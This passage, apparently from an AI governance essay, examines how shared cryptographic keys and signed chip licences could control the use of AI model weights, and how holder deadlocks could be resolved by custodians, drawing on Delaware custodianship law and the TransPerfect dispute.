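Resharing suits routine changes, such as a retirement or a merger between two organisations that hold shares. When a holder leaves after a quarrel, the group should promptly make a new key and encrypt the weights again, before another departure leaves too few holders to decrypt them. A pool of vetted successors like IANA's would help in both cases, since agreeing on a new holder can take much longer than creating a new share.

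Drilling open the officers' boxes is a poor model for weights if the key is shared to restrain the company. A developer that stored every holder's share in its own building could open the boxes whenever it declared an emergency. The same arrangement would be reasonable for a developer worried only about thieves and careless staff, and much safer than giving one engineer the complete key.

Decryption has no direct equivalent of signing ahead. The closest is the protected hardware described earlier, which keeps running the decrypted model until its next authorisation check.

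### Methods that suit chip licences

Chips that check licences resemble resolvers, because they store public keys and may be unreachable for years. If their software can accept a new list of keys, the rule in The Update Framework would suit them well. Under that rule, signatories can leave one at a time, and enough of the new keys must be shown to work before any chip depends on them. Former signatories could still deceive a chip that has spent three years in a warehouse, so its owner should update it before using it.

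With a threshold signature, the signatories could change even if the chip's public keys were built in permanently. The chip would store one public key for the whole group, and the group would reshare the matching private key whenever its membership changed. Because the public key would stay the same, the chip would also accept a licence that former signatories had produced with old shares, and no update could prevent this. That is a serious weakness in chips that rival governments are supposed to control together.

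A large data centre might need millions of licences a day, and a division of work like that between the root key and Verisign's daily keys could help supply them. The signatories could hold a ceremony every quarter to authorise a server to issue licences for the next three months. Whoever ran the server could issue licences they had not intended, so the signatories would need to limit how many it could sign and for which chips.

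The signatories also have to decide how far ahead to sign. IANA's officers can approve months of signatures at once because hardly anyone wants the root zone to go unsigned. Hardly anyone would want the chips that run a hospital's approved models to stop either, and nine months of licences in reserve would keep them working through a pandemic or a dispute between governments. If a large training run had the same reserve, the signatories couldn't stop it by withholding a signature until the nine months ran out.

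## Custodians who can end a deadlock

A nine-month reserve of signed licences gives the signatories nine months to settle a dispute, but they may still disagree when it runs out. A scheme can prepare for this by naming a *custodian*, a party with limited powers to act when the key holders are deadlocked. Company law already provides for custodians. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, a judge can appoint one even if some owners object.

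### Delaware's rule for deadlocked companies

Section 226 of Delaware's corporation law lets any shareholder ask the Court of Chancery, which handles business disputes, for a custodian. Under the text in FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226*, the court may appoint one in three situations:

- The shareholders are so divided that they have failed to replace directors whose terms have expired.
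- The directors are so divided that they cannot get the votes to act, the shareholders cannot end the division, and the business is suffering or faces irreparable injury.
- The company has abandoned its business and has not wound itself up within a reasonable time.

Shareholders who want a custodian appointed to end a deadlock generally have to show that it has lasted a significant time and that less drastic measures cannot resolve it, according to *Delaware Custodians* (2022), a guide by the law firm Richards Layton & Finger.

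A custodian normally keeps the business running, and can sell off the company and distribute the money only if the court specifically orders it. *Giuricich v. Emtrol Corp* (Herrmann, 1982) recounts that an earlier version of the law, from 1949, provided for a receiver with the same broad powers as one appointed for an insolvent company. In that judgment, Herrmann told courts to keep a custodian's authority to a minimum.

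Judges have several ways to follow that advice. *Delaware Chancery Court Appoints Custodian for Deadlocked Corporation* (Pileggi, 2009) describes how the court appointed a custodian, with limited authority and for a limited time, for a company that two brothers owned equally. For a *close corporation*, a type of company with few shareholders, the court can instead appoint a provisional director (FindLaw, *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 352*).

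### The founders of TransPerfect

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded the translation company TransPerfect in 1992, when they were a couple at business school. Elting ended their engagement in 1997. The company grew to more than 3,500 full-time employees and made good profits. Elting owned 50 of its 100 shares, Shawe owned 49, and his mother Shirley owned one, which he treated as his own. The founders were also the only two directors. Shareholder and board decisions therefore both needed the two founders to agree, as in a 2-of-2 key rule.

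The Delaware Supreme Court's judgment, *Shawe v. Elting* (Seitz, 2017), describes how the founders used their vetoes to hold up each other's decisions on hiring, pay, offices and acquisitions, a practice the trial judge called "mutual hostaging". Elting refused to pay the lawyers defending the company in a patent case. Shawe interfered with the payroll and secretly read Elting's emails to her own lawyers. The company had bought no businesses since 2013, although acquisitions had generally supplied 16.5% to 20% of its annual revenue.

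In May 2014, Elting asked the court to appoint a custodian and sell the company. In December, the court turned down a request for an interim custodian before the trial, according to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company* (2014). After the trial, in March 2015, the judge, Andre Bouchard, appointed Robert Pincus, a corporate lawyer, as custodian, but only to mediate.

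After mediation failed, Bouchard decided in August 2015 that the company should be sold. He had considered doing nothing, but the feud was already driving away staff and worrying customers. He had also considered making Pincus a permanent third director to break ties, but the founders were young, so an outsider and the court might have had to supervise the company for decades. Until the sale was complete, Pincus could vote as a third director on important matters that divided the founders.

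### A sale over the owners' objections

In July 2016 Bouchard issued the sale order, which let Pincus choose the winning bidder and sign the contract on the owners' behalf, whether or not they agreed. Shawe appealed, arguing that the court had no power to make the owners of a solvent company sell it.

The Supreme Court ruled against him in February 2017. The majority held that he had raised this argument too late and that it was wrong in any case, because section 226 lets the court "otherwise order". Justice Karen Valihura dissented. She wrote that shares are personal property, and that Delaware statutes allowing someone to take them from an unwilling owner do so explicitly. The parties could not cite any earlier case under section 226 in which a court had ordered such a sale over a shareholder's objection.

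The majority replied that the court could have reached almost the same result by selling the company's subsidiaries and paying out the proceeds. That is a good practical answer, but Valihura was right that the statute gave the owners little warning. People who set up a custodian for shared keys can avoid this argument by stating in writing the most drastic action the custodian may take.

Pincus and his advisers approached about 97 potential buyers. The two leading bidders were Shawe and H.I.G., which owned TransPerfect's main competitor. In November 2017, Shawe agreed to buy Elting's half for $385 million. Three days later, H.I.G. made an offer that would have given Elting about $7.5 million more after tax, and she asked the court to reject the result of the auction she had requested. She complained, among other things, that Pincus had adjusted the value of H.I.G.'s bids for the risk that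 Shawe would sue (Bouchard, 2018, *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc*). Bouchard approved the sale, which closed in May 2018, almost four years after Elting's request.

The sale ended the deadlock and kept the company together, but it left Shawe, whose behaviour the courts had called reprehensible, owning all of it. He paid for it, and the custodian judged his offer the best available. Still, the danger Elting complained of applies to any custodian, who may favour one party because that party is likely to make trouble if it loses.

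### The cost of the custodian

By July 2016, the founders had spent about $27 million on the litigation, and the court had ordered Shawe to pay $7.1 million of Elting's legal fees because he had destroyed evidence and lied under oath. Shawe kept litigating. Another opinion, *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc* (Bouchard, 2021), lists suits that he, his mother or the company brought against Elting's lawyers, her financial adviser, her husband's employer and the custodian.

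Pincus could keep working because the court had given him immunity and made the company pay his legal costs. That protection was expensive. For May 2019 to December 2020, after the sale had closed, he asked for about $3.66 million in fees and expenses, and the court awarded $3.24 million. TransPerfect, now under Shawe's control, says the custodial fees totalled more than $50 million and has accused the custodian and his lawyers of prolonging the dispute to bill more hours. The company is not a neutral source, and the court blamed most of the later fees on Shawe and the company. Even so, a custodian paid by the hour has an incentive to prolong the work.

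Opponents of forced sales also tried to change the law. Cole Schotz's *Delaware Court Orders Sale of Solvent Company's Stock Despite Shareholder Objections* describes a bill to restrict such sales. The bill would have imposed a three-year cooling-off period on disputed sales of profitable companies, but it did not reach the Senate floor in June 2017, according to Delaware Business Now's *Philip Shaw blasts action by Senate committee* (2017).

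The litigation continued after these events, and in June 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the winning bidder had waited too long to sue the custodian for fraud, as Mealey's reported in *3rd Circuit* (2025).

### From signatures to shares

Pincus could sign for an unwilling owner because a court order makes such a signature valid. But an encrypted file opens only with the right key, and a judge cannot recreate a key whose shares are gone. A custodian for shared keys therefore needs its own share or signing key before the deadlock begins.

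Section 226 would also cover only part of the five-holder scheme in the opening example. If the company were registered in Delaware and its two directors fell out, a court-appointed custodian could perhaps take control of the company's two keys. But the auditing firm, the university and the government institute would still hold the other three.

A brief search found no AI proposal that names a custodian to end a deadlock among key holders. The closest is the model locking that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, but its outside body would add another veto and have no special power to act when the others were deadlocked.

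The four designs below are therefore possibilities, which borrow from company law, software contracts and cryptocurrency wallets.

| Design | What triggers it | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral party holds a reserve share | The custodian decides that too many holders are missing | Nobody, unless the contract provides for objections |
| A reserve share becomes usable after a public delay | Some holders publish a claim that others are missing | Any holder, until the delay ends |
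| The custodian can only prolong the present state | A permission is about to expire and the holders have not renewed it | Any holder, but the extension stands in the meantime |
| A court or arbitrator orders holders to act or replaces them | A holder files a complaint | Every holder, at a hearing and perhaps on appeal |

### A reserve share with a neutral party

Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes use *software escrow*. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the software. A custodian could hold a spare key share in the same way and use it if too many of the other holders disappeared.

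The simplest version gives the custodian a sixth share and still requires any three shares. The table uses the earlier assumptions of a 5% chance that a holder is unavailable and a 1% chance that an attacker controls the holder, and applies both to the custodian as well.

| Rule | Missing parties that block | Smallest groups that can open the weights | Chance of deadlock | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
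| 3-of-5, no custodian | 3 | 10 | 0.12% | 0.001% |
| 3-of-6, including the custodian | 4 | 20 | 0.009% | 0.002% |
| 4-of-6, including the custodian | 3 | 15 | 0.22% | 0.000015% |

With the sixth share, a deadlock requires four missing parties instead of three, and the chance of one falls by more than 90%. But the number of three-member groups that can open the weights doubles from 10 to 20, because the custodian can now open them with any two of the original holders.

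One of those groups is the custodian and the company's two directors, who together could act without consent from the auditing firm, the university or the institute. The percentages don't reflect this problem because the calculation treats every holder as equally likely to be corrupt. If the company chooses and pays the custodian, the sixth share could remove most of the protection that the outside holders are meant to provide.

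Raising the threshold to four avoids this, since the directors and the custodian would need another holder. But it makes deadlock more likely than it was without a custodian, because the other holders may now need the custodian's help too.

A custodian's independence depends on who appoints it and who can put pressure on it. In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an early form of *key escrow*. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, and two government offices would each keep half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could collect both halves. Splitting the key guarded against one dishonest official, but both offices answered to the same government.

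*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes holding the identities behind AI agents in escrow in China, and applies this criticism to threshold schemes. The state would probably appoint all the parties, so their independence would be "institutional, not mathematical". The paper also advises against using escrow unless someone can show that the courts restrain the body in charge of it. The same test would be sensible for a custodian of AI keys.

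A powerful depositor could also take back what it has deposited. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could make its promises about AI more believable by placing money, or perhaps computing resources, with a third party. It warns that an aggressive United States with powerful AI might steal the deposit back, although the third party might be able to destroy it first. A custodian under threat could likewise destroy its key share. The five original holders would lose only their backup if they all still had their shares, but if two holders had already disappeared, the remaining three could be permanently deadlocked.

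A neglected reserve share may also turn out to be useless. When the holders refresh their shares, they have to include the custodian, or its old share will no longer work with theirs. The custodian should join every test of the keys for the same reason.

### Waiting for objections

A delay makes it harder for two holders and a custodian to use the reserve share in secret. Some cryptocurrency wallets protect a single owner this way. The owner names several *guardians*, such as friends or a company. If the owner loses the signing key, a majority of the guardians can nominate a new one, which takes effect after a delay, often of a day or two. An owner who still has the old key can cancel an attempted theft during that time.

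Suppose two key holders announce that three others are missing, and that the custodian's share becomes usable after 30 days if none of the three objects. If the announcement is false and each of the three independently has a 5% chance of being out of touch for the whole month, the chance that nobody objects is 0.0125%. If two of them really have lost their keys and closed down, only one can object, and the chance rises to 5%. The delay therefore gives less protection after key holders have been lost, which is when the custodian's share is most useful.

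The effect of an objection matters just as much. If one objection cancels the request permanently, every holder has a veto over the remedy. In the opening example, the institute could object every time and keep the veto it had gained through two other holders' misfortune. If an objection instead sends the dispute to an arbitrator, the institute gets a hearing but doesn't automatically win. This problem doesn't arise with a wallet because its owner has a clear right to overrule the guardians, but no one owns a joint key in that sense.

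Something must also enforce the delay, because a custodian could break a promise to wait. *Time-lock puzzles* hide a secret behind a long series of calculations that must be done one after another, so adding more computers does not speed them up. But a puzzle meant to take 30 days takes only 15 on a computer twice as fast, and an objection cannot stop someone who already has the puzzle from solving it. Protected hardware with a reliable clock could withhold the secret if someone objected, provided nobody could block the objection from reaching the hardware.

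### A custodian who can only keep things running

People have less reason to capture a custodian who cannot make new decisions. This design resembles the usual role of a custodian under section 226. It also resembles the lifetime extensions that Aarne and Petrie suggest for chip rules, except that here an outsider would sign the extensions.

A chip that checks signatures can enforce the limit. It would store the holders' public keys and the custodian's, and treat two kinds of message differently:

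1. For new rules, the chip counts only the holders' signatures and requires three.
2. For an extension, it also accepts the custodian's signature alone.
3. Before accepting an extension from the custodian, it checks that the rules are exactly the ones it already runs and that the new expiry date is no more than 90 days after the old one.
4. It rejects a third extension in a row from the custodian.

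A corrupt custodian could then keep bad rules in force for 180 days, but could not write new ones. If the custodian also refused to act, the permission would expire as it would have without one.

The main weakness is that holders who like the present rules have less reason to negotiate. "The present state" can also be hard to define. Extending permission for a hospital's approved model keeps an existing service running, but granting a training run another allowance lets the developer finish a new model. If the auditor had stopped responding because it wanted the run to stop, the custodian would have overruled it. A custodian's power to extend should therefore cover only finished models in approved uses, and the holders should keep control of training.

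### Why a decryption share is harder to limit

The chip can distinguish an extension from a new rule because they are different messages, but a share of a decryption key has no label showing what it is being used for. In the earlier example of Shamir's method, the line 5 + 3x, modulo 11, hid the number 5, and anyone with two shares could recover it. Suppose a custodian receives a fourth share, the line's value at x = 4, which is 17, or 6 modulo 11. The custodian's contract allows it to use this share only to help replace lost holders.

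If the custodian meets the first holder, whose share is 8, they can ignore the contract and use their two points to recover the secret, 5, even though they were only supposed to replace a lost holder.

Resharing does not solve this by itself, because the custodian and enough old holders could pass the secret to a new group of their friends, who could then decrypt the weights.

Protected hardware could ensure that the custodian's share is used only to replace holders. The device would never reveal the share or help with decryption. It would send encrypted pieces only to the devices of new holders, after checking that those holders were on a list the original group had approved. The list is as important as the device because, without it, a custodian who could only choose new holders could still choose people who would open the weights.

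### Courts and arbitrators

Unlike a device, a court or arbitrator can ask why a holder has not signed. It can order a holder to sign if they are holding out for an unrelated favour, and let a sincere objection stand. It can also decide that a holder has broken the agreement and name a replacement.

The machines still have to be able to act on the arbitrator's order. With multisignatures, the program that checks the signatures could accept a new list of key holders if the arbitrator and two existing holders sign it. With a split decryption key, enough holders of the old shares have to take part in replacing them, so the arbitrator may also need a reserve share.

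Courts can also be slow. Nearly fifteen months passed between Elting's request and the order to sell TransPerfect. Leaving 10,000 chips idle for that long would cost about $600 million, at the $1.3 million a day estimated earlier. An arbitrator with a fixed deadline would be quicker but would have less time to find out who was lying.

TransPerfect also shows how a losing party can look for a friendlier court. The company had moved its registration to Nevada, and in 2019 it sued Pincus there over his fees, although the Delaware Court of Chancery had kept exclusive authority over such disputes. The Court of Chancery held the company and Shawe in contempt. In 2022, the Delaware Supreme Court, in *TransPerfect Global, Inc. v. Pincus*, lifted the contempt finding against Shawe personally but upheld the fees. It added that a contract cannot limit in advance the Court of Chancery's discretion to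 manage a custodianship.

Delaware's courts had authority over the company and its owners, but courts generally cannot force a foreign government to use its key. Courts in two countries could also give the same holder opposite orders, and the holder would probably obey whichever country could harm it more. A government that controlled its courts could use the procedure to take over a scheme by having a judge replace independent holders with loyal ones.

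### Deadlocks that someone wants

A holder may be tempted to create a deadlock in order to trigger any of these remedies. Shirley Shawe accused Elting's financial adviser of helping with a "scheme" to manufacture the deadlock at TransPerfect. A New York court dismissed the suit, and the evidence at trial showed that the founders' conflict was real. But a shareholder who wants a sale that the other owners oppose still has a reason to block agreement.

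When keys are shared, two directors might reject every candidate to replace a university that has left, then ask a sympathetic custodian to choose the replacement. They might also send requests to an address they know a holder no longer uses, then report the holder missing.

Public records of requests and signed refusals make both tricks easier to expose. It also helps if the custodian can only replace missing key-holders, and cannot decide the question that divided the holders. The directors then gain little by staging a deadlock unless the replacement is likely to side with them.

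### An illustrative rule for five holders

The rule below illustrates how the designs could fit together in the opening example. As before, any three of the five holders can approve use of the model. All the shares are in sealed devices, which release them only to approved protected hardware and delete old shares after a replacement. The custodian is a trust company that none of the five controls. It has a sixth share and receives a fixed yearly fee from money set aside at the start.

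1. **Tests.** Every holder and the custodian take part in a monthly key test. A holder who misses two tests in a row has 30 days to prove that it still has its share, and otherwise counts as lost.
2. **Refusals.** A holder who opposes a request signs a refusal. A refusal never allows the custodian to act.
3. **Successors.** Each holder names two possible successors at the start, and all five holders have to accept them.
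4. **Ordinary replacement.** If three working holders agree, they replace a lost holder with the first available successor, without the custodian.
5. **Assisted replacement.** Otherwise, two working holders can ask the custodian to help. It publishes the request and waits 30 days. Any holder can object that the share is not really lost or that the wrong successor has been chosen, and an arbitrator then has 30 days to decide. If the arbitrator misses that deadline, a named deputy decides.
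6. **Limits.** The custodian's device can help replace lost holders but cannot help decrypt the weights.
7. **Existing services.** During a replacement, the custodian can extend permission for uses that the holders have already approved, for up to 120 days in total. It cannot approve a new use.

Suppose the auditing firm wipes its computers and the professor dies in February. Both holders miss the tests on 1 March and 1 April, and count as lost on 1 May. The institute will not help replace them, because it would then lose its veto. The directors ask the custodian to step in, and it publishes their request the same day. The institute objects that the university may still find its key, and the arbitrator rejects the objection at the end of June.

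The directors now use their two devices, and the custodian uses its own, to complete the replacement. A second auditing firm and another researcher at the university receive new shares about four months after the first missed test. If the model was already serving customers, the custodian could have kept that service running in the meantime.

The directors still need one of the three outside holders to agree before they can use the model for anything new, and the institute again has one vote in five. If the new firm and the new researcher share the institute's doubts, all three sign refusals and the company has to accept them.

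The custodian could fail too, so a deputy should hold a sealed copy of the custodian's share. A copy adds another place to attack but no new combination of shares. Giving the deputy a different, seventh share would raise the number of usable three-share combinations to 35 if the devices failed to enforce their limits.

This rule depends heavily on those devices. If the directors could make the custodian's device decrypt the weights, they would no longer need an outside holder. The list of successors also has to stay current, because a firm that agreed to serve may no longer exist in ten years. Any holder could reject a new name, and if the list ran out, the custodian's device could not send a share to anyone.
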